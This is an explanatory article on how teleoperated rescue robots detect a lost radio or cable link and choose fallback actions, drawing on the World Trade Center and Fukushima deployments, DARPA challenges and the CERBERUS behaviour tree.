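# How rescue robots decide when they lose contact with their operators

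## Rescue robots and how they lose contact

Responders use rescue robots to search, take measurements and carry things in parts of disaster sites that people cannot reach or safely enter. Nearly all of these robots are teleoperated, which means that a person at a distance, the operator, watches the robot's camera pictures and drives it from moment to moment. Teleoperation needs a radio or cable connection, and both are hard to maintain where robots are most useful, such as inside a collapsed building, a mine or a damaged reactor. A robot has a lost link when commands, sensor data or both no longer pass between it and the operator. A degraded link still works, but is too slow, delayed or intermittent for normal driving. What the robot does next depends on the equipment and software its builders gave it. Some robots stand still until the battery runs out, and a few can finish the search and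 come back with a map.

### The machines and their work

The push to build rescue robots dates from 1995, the year of the Kobe earthquake and the Oklahoma City bombing. In *Search and Rescue Robotics*, a handbook chapter on the field up to 2006, Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues make the case for these robots with survival figures. About 80% of the people who survive an urban disaster are on the surface of the rubble or in plain view. Only 20% come from the interior, although most of the victims are often there, and the death rate peaks after 48 hours. A robot that can get deep into a collapse quickly might help more of the people inside survive. Robots also map the site, inspect damaged structures, measure gas or radiation and carry supplies. They can let a doctor see and talk to a trapped person during the four to ten hours it usually takes to dig someone out.

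Most ground rescue robots run on tracks. As Delmerico, Mintchev and colleagues point out in *The Current State and Future Outlook of Rescue Robotics*, tracks are stable and make route planning simple, but a tracked robot needs a continuous path. A legged robot can step over obstacles that a tracked one must drive around, but it is harder to control and must see the ground well enough to choose each foothold. In early 2018, where their survey ends, Delmerico and colleagues could name only one four-legged research robot that had done real-world work, the Swiss-built ANYmal. Flying robots avoid the ground and can enter through small openings, but they carry little, fly briefly and break easily if they hit something, so some designers put theirs inside a protective cage. They have nonetheless become the usual choice for viewing a disaster from above. According to Schneider and Wildermuth (2019),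 in *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark*, the response to a ferry sinking was the only disaster response with robots since 2011 that had not used a flying one.

People still drive rescue robots partly for technical reasons. Robin Murphy led one of the robot teams at the World Trade Center in 2001, the first known use of robots in urban search and rescue. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) gives three reasons why operators drove every robot there: the site was more complex than anyone had expected, the sensors were too limited, and rescuers would not have accepted anything else. Rubble has hazards above and below the robot as well as in front of it, and the robot often cannot go around them. Recognising victims is even harder. One video frame from the site showed three sets of human remains, but the rescuers who watched it repeatedly at the time identified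 only one.

Better technology does not automatically lead responders to accept autonomous robots. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, responders had small aircraft that could fly a programmed route autonomously, but they did not use the feature because they wanted to point the aircraft at things themselves. Murphy and colleagues concluded that responders want a robot that works as an extension of themselves.

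Teleoperation has its own problems, though. In the New York videotapes, the robot was stuck on top of debris or in the wrong configuration for 8.9% of an average run. Operators also spent about a tenth of the running time adjusting headlights, which had no effect because the camera was already compensating. Murphy and colleagues argued from such problems that robots needed more autonomy. In 2019, Schneider and Wildermuth found that rescue robots were still either teleoperated or only partly autonomous, with higher levels of autonomy confined to experimental systems.

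### What a robot needs to act alone

Three of the robots that went to New York each lacked a different thing they would have needed to operate without contact. The Inuktun micro-Tracs, a shoebox-sized tracked vehicle, had no battery on board and drew power through the same cable that carried its commands, so cutting the cable would have shut it down. The larger Foster-Miller Solem had batteries but no on-board computer, so it could not have steered itself without its radio. The iRobot Packbot had both a battery and a computer, but nobody had software that could drive it autonomously.

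Batteries limit how long a robot can operate. Schneider and Wildermuth suggest that a ground robot should run for more than an hour, but they accept less from a flying one. Robots can carry several kinds of sensor. A lidar measures distances to surrounding surfaces by timing the return of laser pulses, and it works in the dark. Cameras add colour and texture but need light. An inertial measurement unit measures acceleration and rotation, and odometry estimates distance travelled from the turning of wheels or tracks. Odometry quickly becomes inaccurate on rubble because tracks slip and spin, and the Solem's readings were of no use. In 2001 a lidar was too big for an Inuktun to carry, and the 2006 handbook chapter still listed a miniature range sensor as the main thing missing from rescue robots other than marine ones.

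Satellite positioning does not work under rubble or earth either, so the robot has to work out its position from its own sensors, without an existing map. The standard method is simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which runs as a loop. The program predicts the robot's new position from odometry or the inertial sensor, then looks for the position where the latest lidar scan or camera image best fits the map so far. The two estimates usually differ slightly, so the program combines them, adds the new scan or image to the map at the corrected position, and repeats the process.

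The combining step often uses a Kalman filter, which gives more weight to less uncertain estimates. Suppose odometry puts the robot 10 m down a corridor with a typical error of 0.4 m, while the scan match puts it at 9.5 m with a typical error of 0.2 m. Each weight is proportional to the inverse square of the error, so the scan match counts four times as much. The combined estimate is 9.6 m with an error of about 0.18 m, slightly better than either source alone. Small errors still add up over a long route, but if the robot returns to a place it has already mapped, the program can recognise the place and correct the whole track in between. The map is the product of the search, and a robot that has lost contact also needs it to find its way back.

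Software then turns the map into movement. Engineers write some of it by hand, as explicit rules and search procedures. They train other parts by letting a program adjust its own parameters over many examples or trial runs until it does the job well. Hand-written rules are easier to inspect, while training helps with tasks for which nobody can write good rules, such as recognising a person in a dusty image. Most recent systems use both. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes how the robots of a rival team, CSIRO Data61, explored by heading for the most informative edge of the known map, but used a controller trained by trial and reward to get through narrow gaps.

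### How radio and cable fail

A radio signal in open air weakens as it spreads out, so a receiver at twice the distance gets a quarter of the power. A solid material also absorbs a fixed share of the remaining signal with every metre. If one metre of a hypothetical material let through a tenth of the power, three metres would let through a thousandth. Concrete and earth both absorb radio signals in this way, and they absorb more when wet.

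Steel is worse because it reflects radio waves instead of letting them through. Among steel beams, the signal reaches a robot mostly through gaps and by bouncing off the metal, and the reflected copies can cancel each other out. At 2.4 GHz, a common Wi-Fi frequency, the wavelength is about 12 cm, so moving the robot by a hand's breadth may cut off the video or restore it. Murphy and colleagues describe wireless communication inside the rubble of commercial buildings as unpredictable and "generally nonexistent" because of the steel.

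Corners also weaken the signal. Short radio waves bend around an edge less than long ones do, so a robot that turns into a side tunnel can lose contact within a few metres. Lower frequencies would travel better around corners and through earth, but engineers cannot simply switch to them because they carry less data, and an operator who drives by camera needs video with little delay.

The disaster and the response to it also disrupt communications. Telephone and mobile networks may be down, and satellite phones jam because every agency is using them. In realistic exercises, responders' temporary wireless networks filled quickly and had no way to prioritize messages. Tests can miss all of these problems. Many training sites contain far less metal than a real collapse, and Murphy and colleagues warn that the radio test results are too optimistic.

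A cable avoids the problems radio has with absorption, corners and congestion. It can also carry power, which allows a much smaller robot, and if it is strong enough it doubles as a lifeline. Its drawbacks are mechanical. At the World Trade Center, each tethered robot needed a second person to handle the line. That person pulled on it about once a minute to stop it from tangling, and slightly more often to help the robot over an obstacle or deeper into the rubble. One robot caught its tether on reinforcing bars while climbing back to street level from a boiler room. Rescuers retrieved it only because it had found a promising void and they were going in anyway. Optical fibre carries far more data than radio, but it is fragile. After the explosion of January 2006 at the Sago mine in West Virginia, the US Mine Safety and Health Administration sent in a robot of over 500 kg with a fibre-optic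 tether. The fibre survived, though it had been damaged in earlier tests and mine re-openings. The robot got stuck on rails after about 700 m.

A robot on radio can move freely but may lose its signal, while one on a cable stays in contact until the cable gives out. After New York, Murphy recommended that even wireless robots have a communications line attached to the safety rope. The later handbook chapter also favored a hybrid, in which the robot works mainly on a tether and goes off it for short stretches on a local radio link. Operators can also extend radio range by leaving relays along the route.

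### The Solem at the World Trade Center, 2001

The Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), which coordinated the robot teams in New York, had robots on site from 11 September to 2 October 2001. During the rescue phase, which lasted until 21 September, the robots explored eight voids. They routinely went 5 to 20 m in, whereas search cameras on poles could see about 2 m. The robots found remains but no survivors.

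Only one of these eight runs used a wireless robot. On the shift of 16–17 September, a crane opened a network of three tunnels at WTC Building 4, and the searchers had 20 minutes before the cranes were due to start again. They chose the wireless Solem because it was faster than an Inuktun (a top speed of 0.5 m per second against 0.076) and more likely to climb the rubble. Its radio link was intermittent for 1 minute 40 seconds of the run, during which the operator saw black frames. At seven minutes, the connection failed completely while the robot was on its way back, an estimated 30 to 40 feet (9 to 12 m) from the entry. The Solem stopped. The team pulled on its safety rope, but the rope broke and nobody recovered the robot. For later work the operators switched to steel cables.

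In her published account, Murphy attributes the loss of contact to wireless dropout in the rubble. According to the handbook chapter, the density of the rubble interfered significantly with wireless networks. AAAI, the artificial-intelligence society, reported a talk in which Murphy said that the robot's antennas had shorted. Both explanations may be true, since an already weak link would not have survived damage to an antenna, but the second deserves less weight because it comes from a report of a talk. The radio's normal line-of-sight range in the published account, 4.8 m, is almost certainly a misprint, because it is less than the robot's distance from the entry when contact ended.

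The Solem was perhaps a dozen metres from safety, on ground it had just crossed, and its batteries had charge. A program that retraced the last few minutes of driving might have brought the robot out, but it might also have rolled it over. The Solem was the only robot on the pile to flip upside down, and righting it took some careful pulling on the rope.

### Quince at Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

Ten years later, the engineers at Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese nuclear plant wrecked by an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011, knew in advance that radio would not be enough. Their robot Quince, built by the Chiba Institute of Technology, Tohoku University and the International Rescue System Institute, was a 26 kg tracked vehicle with four swivelling tracked arms for climbing stairs. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported in August 2012 that wireless signals did not reach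 Quince inside the reactor buildings, so its operators communicated with it there through a cable. The builders had also exposed its electrical parts to gamma rays before the missions to test whether they would last.

Asama (2021), in *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima*, lists Quince's missions. On 24 June 2011 it failed to sample contaminated water in a basement and install a water gauge. It surveyed the third floor of the unit 2 reactor building on 8 July and helped to check a core spray system on 22 July. On 20 October it completed a survey of the fifth floor of unit 2, but on the way back down it stopped on the third floor, where it remained.

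The accounts agree on the date and place but differ somewhat on the cause. TEPCO, the plant's operator, said only that the robot had become "inoperable", in a statement quoted by Nuclear Engineering International. Asama attributes the failure to communication problems. The magazine's 2012 article reports that the communications cable snagged. According to Asahi Asia & Japan Watch's *Disaster relief robot Quince stuck in Fukushima reactor*, the robot stopped first and lost communication later. These accounts are consistent if the cable caught, held the robot in place and then failed, but that sequence is an inference.

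Quince was still on the third floor in August 2012, and Modern Power Systems' *Fukushima unit 2 undergoes survey by robot* describes it as abandoned. On 21 October 2011, the day after the robot was lost, TEPCO published its measurements on floor plans in *Result of Airborne Radiation and Temperature of 1st to 5th floor*. This shows an advantage of working with a live connection for as long as it lasts, because operators can keep the data even if they lose the robot. If a robot gets stuck while surveying out of contact, they don't receive anything it has found since its last transmission. The two successors, Quince 2 and Quince 3, carried an automatic cable winder and a radio as well.

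It is less clear that autonomy would have saved Quince than the Solem. A robot on a snagged cable cannot drive home, whatever its software, unless it can release the cable. Even then, Quince would have had to get down from the third floor with nobody watching. The robot that got tangled in the boiler room, the Solem and Quince all ran into trouble on the way back. The return was harder for the two tethered robots because they had to deal with all the line they had laid on the way in.

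### From teleoperation to full autonomy

Schneider and Wildermuth define autonomy as the degree to which a robot can decide its next action without human intervention, and treat it as a continuous scale. In teleoperation, at one end, the operator controls every function directly over a continuous data link. In full autonomy, at the other end, the robot completes its entire mission on its own. In supervised autonomy, between the two, the robot handles some functions itself while a person sets the goals and can step in.

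The middle of the scale covers a wide range. At its lower end, a pilot picks a destination and the autopilot flies there. Further up, a robot searches a bounded area and stops to alert its operator when it finds something. Further still, it searches the whole area, locates every object of interest and provides a marked map at the end. A robot can also move along the scale during a mission as control passes between it and the operator, which is called variable autonomy. When the link is lost, the robot loses the operator's contribution and keeps only the autonomy it already had, which for the Solem was none.

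Schneider and Wildermuth still listed a continuous link to the operator as a requirement for any rescue robot, whatever its degree of autonomy. The DARPA Subterranean Challenge (SubT), which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency ran for three years at a cost of $82 million, assumed instead that teams could not rely on constant communications. Alongside a simulation track, teams with physical robots competed in man-made tunnels in August 2019 and in a multi-storey underground structure in February 2020. The organisers cancelled a cave round planned for August 2020, but the final in September 2021 combined all three settings. Only one person per team, the Human Supervisor, could manage the robots during a run. In the deciding round, each team had 30 minutes to set up and 60 minutes to find up to 40 objects, including mannequins standing in for survivors, backpacks, mobile phones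 and gas-filled rooms. Teams scored a point for each report that gave the correct type of object and a position within 5 m of the true one, and the organisers limited the number of reports to discourage guessing. Team CERBERUS, a partnership of US and European universities and companies, won on 23 September 2021 with ANYmal legged robots, several kinds of flying robot and a tethered roving robot that served as a communications hub for the others. The other finalists were CoSTAR, CSIRO Data61, CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, Explorer, MARBLE, Coordinated Robotics and Robotika.

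## Detecting a lost link

Radio links rarely fail all at once. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021), which describes the robots of the SubT finalist CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, notes that a lost connection usually means the link is unstable rather than dead. The robot's software therefore has to decide how bad the link must get before it counts as lost. That threshold should depend on which part of the link has failed and what the operator can still do.

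### Partial and complete loss

The continuous link that Schneider and Wildermuth require also has to carry data in both directions, with little delay and normally with enough bandwidth for live video. A link can fail any one of these requirements while still meeting the others.

If commands stop getting through but video still arrives, the operator can watch but not steer. They can save the pictures, note hazards and tell rescuers where the robot is, but the robot has to make every decision about movement. The operator may take a while to notice the fault, because the video looks normal and the only sign is that the robot doesn't respond to commands.

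If the video fails but commands still arrive, the operator can halt the robot or send it to a point on the map received so far, but steering from moment to moment becomes guesswork. *ASAP-MO* (2025), a report on field deployments of a robot fleet, found that operators needed both the camera feed and the map of lidar points to drive effectively.

When the link is delayed, the operator's commands reach the robot late. *Scientific Exploration of Challenging Planetary Analog Environments* describes a 2023 test of legged robots with an artificial 5-second round-trip delay. At 0.5 m/s, a robot covers 2.5 m between seeing an obstacle and receiving the operator's reaction. The operator can still choose tasks and destinations, or move the robot a short way and wait. Low bandwidth has a similar effect, because the operator must decide from fewer and smaller pictures. *Supervised Autonomous Locomotion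 and Manipulation for Disaster Response with a Centaur-like Robot* (Klamt, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot with controls ranging from a joystick to autonomous grasping. On a poor link, the controls that need only occasional instructions remain useful.

When all communication is lost, the operator cannot direct the robot and must rely on instructions set beforehand. They can still make decisions about the rest of the rescue, such as whether to wait or send another machine.

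### Heartbeats and timeouts

A robot may stop receiving commands because it has lost contact or because the operator has let go of the joystick. To tell these cases apart, engineers add a heartbeat, a short message that one side sends at regular intervals even when it has nothing to report. The receiver counts consecutive missed messages and resets the count to zero whenever one arrives. When the count reaches a set threshold, the software declares the link lost. The timeout is the interval multiplied by the threshold.

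The interval between messages varies a lot. In *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), heartbeats from a far-ranging SubT robot reached the base about one second apart. The robot in *Real-Time Remote Control via VR over Limited Wireless Connectivity* (2024) sends a ping, a message that the other end returns automatically, every 0.1 seconds. The robots of Tranzatto and colleagues also counted consecutive failed pings.

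A heartbeat sent from robot to base shows the operator that the robot is running, but the robot cannot use it to check whether commands can get through. A ping tests both directions at once, so it cannot show which one failed. To distinguish the two failures, each side can send its own numbered heartbeats and include in each the number of the last one it received.

The threshold is a compromise between reacting late and reacting to nothing. Suppose the base sends one heartbeat a second and the link loses each with a probability p of 20%, independently of the others. Let T(k) be the average wait, in messages, for k misses in a row. The software must first count k − 1 misses. The next message then either goes missing, with probability p, or arrives and resets the count. This gives

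T(k) = (T(k − 1) + 1) / p, with T(0) = 0.

For p = 0.2, the waits for thresholds of one to five are 5, 30, 155, 780 and 3,905 messages. With a threshold of three, the robot raises an alarm every 155 seconds on a link that is poor but usable, or about 23 times in an hour-long mission. With a threshold of five, it does so about every 65 minutes. However, a higher threshold lets the robot travel farther after a real loss. At 0.5 m/s, it travels up to 1.5 m before the third miss and up to 2.5 m before the fifth, plus its braking distance.

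The calculation is only as good as the assumption of independence, and in rubble that assumption is poor. Behind a steel beam, or in a spot where reflections cancel the signal, a robot tends to lose many messages together. Suppose the link still loses 20% of messages overall, but after one miss the next message has an 80% chance of going missing too. The average burst is then five messages long, and the figures change completely:

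| Misses before alarm | Distance travelled at 0.5 m/s | Average time between alarms, independent losses | Average time between bursts that trigger an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 m | 155 s | 39 s |
| 4 | 2.0 m | 13 min | 49 s |
| 5 | 2.5 m | 65 min | 61 s |

Raising the threshold from three to five removes 96% of the alarms when losses are independent, but only about a third when they are not. An engineer who measured only the average loss rate would badly underestimate how often the robot will react. It is also debatable whether these are false alarms, because the operator cannot reach the robot for five seconds. Whether that counts as a lost link depends on what the robot is doing, since five seconds matters little when it is standing still but a lot when it is on a staircase.

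Published tests tend to measure how quickly a robot reacts to a lost link and leave the rate of false alarms to later work. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports twelve trials in which the researchers cut communication to a humanoid by four methods, including switching off the access point and disconnecting an antenna. The robot came to a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. The researchers deferred measuring the rate of unnecessary stops to a follow-up study, although a robot that stops too often is also of little use.

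Besides counting missed heartbeats, a robot can use measurements from its radios, which can provide a warning before contact ends. The radios in *ACHORD* (2022) reported their signal-to-noise ratio and loss rate to the robot's software. Heartbeats can also make a link seem better than it is, because they are small enough to get through when a map can't. According to *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), the robots of the SubT finalist CoSTAR checked whether their store of unsent data was shrinking after they returned to a strong signal. If it had not shrunk within 60 seconds, a robot treated the network as possibly congested and moved to a spot nearer the base.

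A heartbeat is not useful for robots that are expected to be out of contact most of the time. In *iHERO* (2024), robots instead agree on places to meet and exchange data. If a robot does not arrive within a set waiting period, its partner treats it as failed.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals, 2015

Six years before the SubT final, DARPA tested how well people and robots could work together over a deliberately bad link. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015, 23 teams each had an hour to attempt eight tasks in a mock disaster site: drive a car, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, complete a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. *Why So Many Robots Struggled with the DARPA Challenge* (Crowe, 2015) reports that only three teams completed all eight.

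The network limits were milder in the Trials of December 2013. *On The Effects of The Variations In Network Characteristics* (2023) reports that the organisers alternated between good minutes (1 Mbit/s, with a delay of 50 ms each way) and bad ones (100 kbit/s and 500 ms). The Finals used two links, described in *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals* by IWL, the company that supplied the network emulators. A small two-way link of 9,600 bit/s stayed open throughout and carried the operators' commands. A large one-way link sent back pictures and 3D scans at 300 Mbit/s while the robot was outside the building. Once the robot went in, the emulator blocked the large link except for bursts of exactly one second, each of which could carry as much data as the small link could in almost nine hours. The blackouts between bursts followed a schedule the teams did not know. They lasted up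 to 30 seconds early in the run, grew shorter on average and stopped after 45 minutes.

The set-up also showed that a ping can be a misleading measure of delay. IWL gives a typical ping time of 1.25 seconds, while the official account, *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Krotkov and colleagues, 2018), gives about 0.5 seconds. Whichever figure is right, ping times differed from the delay of other traffic because the pings saturated the bandwidth the emulator allowed them, according to Krotkov and colleagues.

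Teams adapted mainly by deciding what to send. Some compressed a complete set of images and scans so that it took a third of a second to send, and sent it three times a second so that at least one copy would fit into any burst. Others used small probe messages to detect a burst, then asked the robot for data over the small link. *NimbRo Rescue* (Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues, 2018) describes the system used by the University of Bonn team, which came fourth. Once a second, their software sent a single packet of about 7,600 bits over the small link. It contained a camera image of 160 × 120 pixels, the robot's joint positions, up to 125 points outlining the gripper and nearby objects, and the loudness at a microphone on the hand, which let the operators tell whether the drill was running. A computer beside the course stored the latest full-quality data and streamed it constantly so that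 it could get through during any burst.

Between bursts, operators worked with old pictures. Boston Engineering (2022), which led a study of the Finals for DARPA, describes a common technique in which the screen showed two figures of the robot, one where it had been when the last scan arrived and a "ghost" in its current pose. Operators could also place a virtual valve over the real one in the scan and use it to plan the hand movement. The method fails when the robot's estimate of its own position is wrong. Some robots made the correct grasping movements but missed the valve because it was beside the hand.

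IWL and Boston Engineering disagree about whether more autonomous robots did better. IWL observed that the more successful robots tended to use the least data, and took this as a sign of greater autonomy. Boston Engineering found little correlation between autonomy and performance. The teams' placings fit Boston Engineering's view better. According to Crowe, the Bonn team relied on fairly direct control with nine people. MIT, which Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session* describes as choosing as little contact as possible, came seventh. Boston Engineering also has better evidence. Its team watched the operators of the 20 teams that agreed to take part, according to *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017), whereas IWL inferred autonomy from network traffic.

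The Finals are weak evidence about how robots handle a complete loss of contact, because the small link never closed and Boston Engineering saw no robot work without some input from its operator. The company expected a complete blackout in a real deployment to require much more autonomy.

### Who may take control

The team from IHMC, which came second, used what Crowe calls a sliding scale of autonomy, with the operator taking over when the robot got stuck. This is variable autonomy, which requires rules for who may switch control and on what signal. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, distinguish human-initiative control, where only the operator can switch, from mixed-initiative control, where the robot's software can switch too. A robot that has to act during a lost link needs mixed-initiative control, because the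 operator can no longer tell it to switch.

Their software bases the switch on progress. A route planner calculates how fast the robot could ideally be moving towards its goal, and the software subtracts the actual speed to get an error e. It then smooths the error over time:

E(t) = 0.06 e(t) + 0.94 E(t − 1).

In the simplest version, control switches between the operator and the software when the error E exceeds 0.07 m/s. A stopped robot has the maximum error of 0.1 m/s and crosses that threshold after 20 updates. In a pilot, this version switched far too often. The researchers replaced it with rules that also prevent a switch while the robot is reversing, since whoever is driving may be backing out of a difficult position. In simulation, the new version improved navigation and reduced the operators' workload compared with human-initiative control. With a real robot, the operator and the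 software came into conflict over control.

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin mention lost communication as a case where such a switch would help, but they did not test it. Slow progress would be a poor sign of a lost link, because this software cannot distinguish a robot that has paused so its operator can study a wall from one whose commands have stopped arriving.

*TEAR* (Zhang, Liu and Li, 2026) describes a program that runs on the robot and combines the delay, irregularity and loss of incoming commands with camera-based estimates of whether the task is going well. It calculates a score for an imminent handover and switches control when the score reaches 0.40. It cannot switch again until the score has dropped below 0.30 and 20 updates have passed, which stops control from flipping back and forth. In the tests, a laboratory arm put toy ducks on a plate while the link varied between good, poor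 and completely blocked. Over the simulated and real trials, the success rate was close to that of continuous teleoperation, although the operator was in control for only 19.8–27.4% of the steps. Each method had only ten trials in each setting, and people made four of the switches in the real trials by hand. The task was also very different from driving through a collapsed building.

Working responders have much less than this. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos et al., 2022) describes a five-day exercise in Karlsruhe with KHG, the German nuclear industry's accident-response organisation. All of KHG's robots are fully teleoperated. In the main mission, a trainee drove a tracked robot with an arm to a mock-up room, opened the door, put a small "radioactive" object into a shielded container and drove out again. A second robot followed to give another camera view. Three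 trainees took about 65 minutes on average, and two needed a team member at the site to guide them out safely.

The researchers concluded that performance was limited mainly because poor lighting, narrow camera views and the arm's many joints took up the operator's attention. They recommended variable autonomy as a gradual step that cautious responders might accept, and professional operators at KHG told them they wanted it introduced gradually. The exercise cannot show that variable autonomy works, because it did not test it and the three runs were done by visiting researchers who already favoured the idea. The exercise does make it plausible that an operator this busy should not also be responsible for noticing that the link is failing.

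### When the link returns

A robot should not return control to the operator as soon as one message arrives, because an intermittent link would soon drop again. Waiting for ten heartbeats in a row, for example, would take ten seconds on a clean link. It would take 42 seconds on average if each heartbeat still had a one-in-five chance of being lost, independently of the others.

Old commands are another hazard. If the network stores a command to drive forward and delivers it after the outage, the robot acts on a decision made before the scene changed. Commands therefore need a time stamp and an expiry limit. In the real trials of Zhang and colleagues, a command expired after 500 ms and the arm held its last target position. Holding the last command would be dangerous for a vehicle if that command was a speed, because the vehicle would keep moving.

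Automatic restarts are convenient, but they work only if the robot is in a fit state. *Robust Immersive Telepresence and Mobile Telemanipulation* (2023) describes a contest for remotely operated robots in which command delays of over 100 ms paused one robot's arms, which restarted by themselves when messages returned. But after one wrist hit a stone box hard enough to disable the arm, the pressure prevented a restart until the operator lowered the robot's torso.

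The operator's and robot's plans can also diverge during an outage. The operator may have chosen a new route on an outdated map while the robot was partway through another task. *Underground Multi-robot Systems at Work* (2025) shows a simple way to handle this when tasks have a fixed order. With its Wi-Fi off, a small mining robot continued positioning its legs, waited for the network, and reported that it had finished before the next step began. A search has no fixed order. *Tele-Traversability* (2026) points out that more capable robots bring a risk of disagreement with the operator. After an outage, the two would also be working from different information.

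The operator's screen can hide an outage. The virtual-reality system mentioned above keeps moving its virtual robot along the last calculated path during an outage, so the virtual robot jumps less when contact returns. But in a blackout the virtual robot shows what the real robot should have done, so Boston Engineering recommends displaying the last confirmed state next to it.

Before taking over, the operator needs to know where the robot is and how certain that position is, whether the robot is stable, what it is doing and about to do, and which faults it has. This information and the coordinates of any victim are small enough to send before video. If the robot has found a victim it hasn't yet reported, it should include the coordinates in the same first message in case the link fails again. The robot can then keep control until the operator explicitly confirms the takeover. The legged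 robots in the planetary tests also recorded a panorama of their surroundings while out of contact and sent it once communication was restored.

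## Stopping, landing, backtracking or carrying on

A robot that detects a lost link follows its fallback behaviour until it hands control back. Its builders or operator choose this behaviour in advance for a lost link or a fault. The robot may stop, land, fly back to its launch point, carry on with its task or backtrack, which means driving back along the path it has travelled until contact returns. A good fallback behaviour leads to a safe state, the condition that carries the least risk when the mission cannot continue as planned.

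The safe state depends on the type of robot. A tracked robot can switch off its motors and stay where it is, but a legged robot may need power just to stand, and a drone can hover only until its battery runs down. The DARPA Triage Challenge (DTC) is a contest for robots that find and assess casualties. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) for the finals require a ground robot to come to a standstill within 30 seconds when its team triggers the wireless emergency stop, and to stay there until an operator takes manual control. A drone must hover or return to its launch point instead. The organisers have a second wireless stop, which pauses a ground robot without cutting its power so that a legged robot doesn't fall over.

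Emergency stops of this kind need a working radio signal. When the robot loses its link, it can only use a response it already has on board, and the right response depends on the situation as well as the machine.

### Why no single action is safe everywhere

A drone's standard response to a lost link is to return to launch. This makes sense in open air, where the drone can climb above obstacles and fly straight back by satellite positioning. Indoors, the ceiling and walls are in the way and there is little or no satellite signal. DARPA calls return-to-launch hazardous indoors because it makes a crash much more likely, and advises teams to set small drones that will enter buildings to land in place. Under the emergency-stop rules, however, drones that stay outside may not land where they are unless the operator tells them to.

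A drone that lands where it is may come down on water, a staircase or a person. The DTC rules reduce the danger to people by allowing indoors only drones that weigh up to 300 g or have propeller guards. They also forbid drones to hover directly over a casualty. A drone that has landed on the course may not take off again during that run, even if contact returns a second later. With the bursty link in the earlier example, a drone set to land after three missed heartbeats would be on the floor after about 40 seconds on average.

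Hovering briefly before landing would therefore help, if there is room. DARPA guarantees a square metre of clear hovering space inside every doorway on its course, but a real building may not have that space. A drone with a lidar and a good map could also fly back out through the openings it has just used. Landing is still a sensible default for a small drone that may have neither the sensors nor the charge for that flight.

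A tracked robot that stops in the only passage protects itself but may block the rescue. Two people could probably drag a 26 kg robot like Quince aside, but not a 500 kg one like the robot that got stuck in the Sago mine. Backtracking all the way out would clear the passage, unless another robot or a rescuer is coming in. A better fallback would be to drive to the nearest point where the passage is wide enough for someone to get past, and wait there. The robot can find that point by comparing its own width with the width of the passage on a lidar map.

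Spreading fire makes waiting dangerous for the robot. Suppose a robot is 60 m inside a building and moves at 0.5 m/s, and in two minutes fire will block its way out at a point 20 m from the entrance. It needs 80 seconds to reach that point, so it can wait at most 40 seconds for the link to recover. If it leaves later, backtracking takes it into the fire, and carrying on may be the only way to escape. The robot will rarely know how fast the fire is spreading, but it can measure temperature. A simple rule could make it wait less when the air gets hotter and stop it from backtracking towards the heat.

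When a robot loses contact beside a victim, its best action depends on whether the operator knows about the victim. If the robot has already sent the position, staying is useful because a doctor can talk to the victim through it once the link recovers. If it has not, the discovery is stored only on the robot. If contact ended 50 m back along the route, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s could reach that point, report the victim and return in under four minutes, while digging someone out usually takes hours. The main argument against leaving is the risk of injuring the victim, who may have moved an arm or leg in front of the tracks. A robot that cannot check the ground around it should stay still, even though this delays the report.

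Carrying on is the hardest choice to defend when the robot has found a victim but hasn't reported the find, though it may be right in an empty tunnel with plenty of battery charge left. To tell such situations apart, the robot needs software that checks several conditions before choosing an action.

### The CERBERUS behaviour tree

The ANYmal robots of Team CERBERUS, which won the SubT final, used a behaviour tree for this purpose. A behaviour tree is a branching program that runs repeatedly and picks the robot's next action by priority. Tranzatto and colleagues describe the blocks of theirs as follows:

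1. If the robot has not moved for a set time, the program makes it backtrack.
2. If the operator has sent a command, the program gives it priority over requests from other software on the robot.
3. If the operator has set an out-of-contact budget, here the time the robot may spend exploring beyond radio range, the program checks whether that time is up. If it is, the robot heads home.
4. If there is no such budget, the program checks the connection with pings. After a set number of consecutive failures, the robot backtracks until the connection returns.
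5. The program passes the next destination to the navigation software.
6. If the operator or the exploration software has requested an inspection, the program holds other requests until the robot has finished it.

When a block succeeds, the program moves on to the next. When a block fails or there are no more blocks to run, the program sleeps until the next pass.

When the link is lost, a robot without a time budget turns back once enough pings have failed, while a robot with one keeps exploring until the timer runs out. The operator decides whether to set a budget while still in contact, and can decide differently for each robot and area. The budget covers only the outward trip. In the final, CERBERUS set budgets of 5 to 13 minutes and allowed the same time again for the return, so a robot could be away for up to 26 minutes.

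A robot that has failed its ping check retraces its own path, while one whose budget has expired uses its exploration planner to find a route home through the whole map. That route may be shorter or avoid an obstacle, but it may also cross ground the robot has never walked on. In the preliminary runs, the team found that the planner could choose slopes too steep to cross safely, because its map had a resolution of only 20 cm. They changed it to compare several short routes and pick the one with the lowest maximum slope.

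Before each new stretch of exploration, the planner also checks whether the robot has enough endurance left to complete the stretch and get home. If not, it sends the robot home immediately, even if the budget has not run out.

Other parts of the tree handle failed plans. If the navigation software marks the robot's own position as impossible, perhaps because the position estimate has drifted, the program clears the local height map and repeats the last command. If the robot cannot reach a destination chosen by its exploration planner within a set time, it backtracks while the planner keeps searching for a new route. If the operator chose the destination and the route is impossible, the program informs the operator. When contact is lost, the operator doesn't receive that message, and the robot depends on the timer or the ping check to bring it back.

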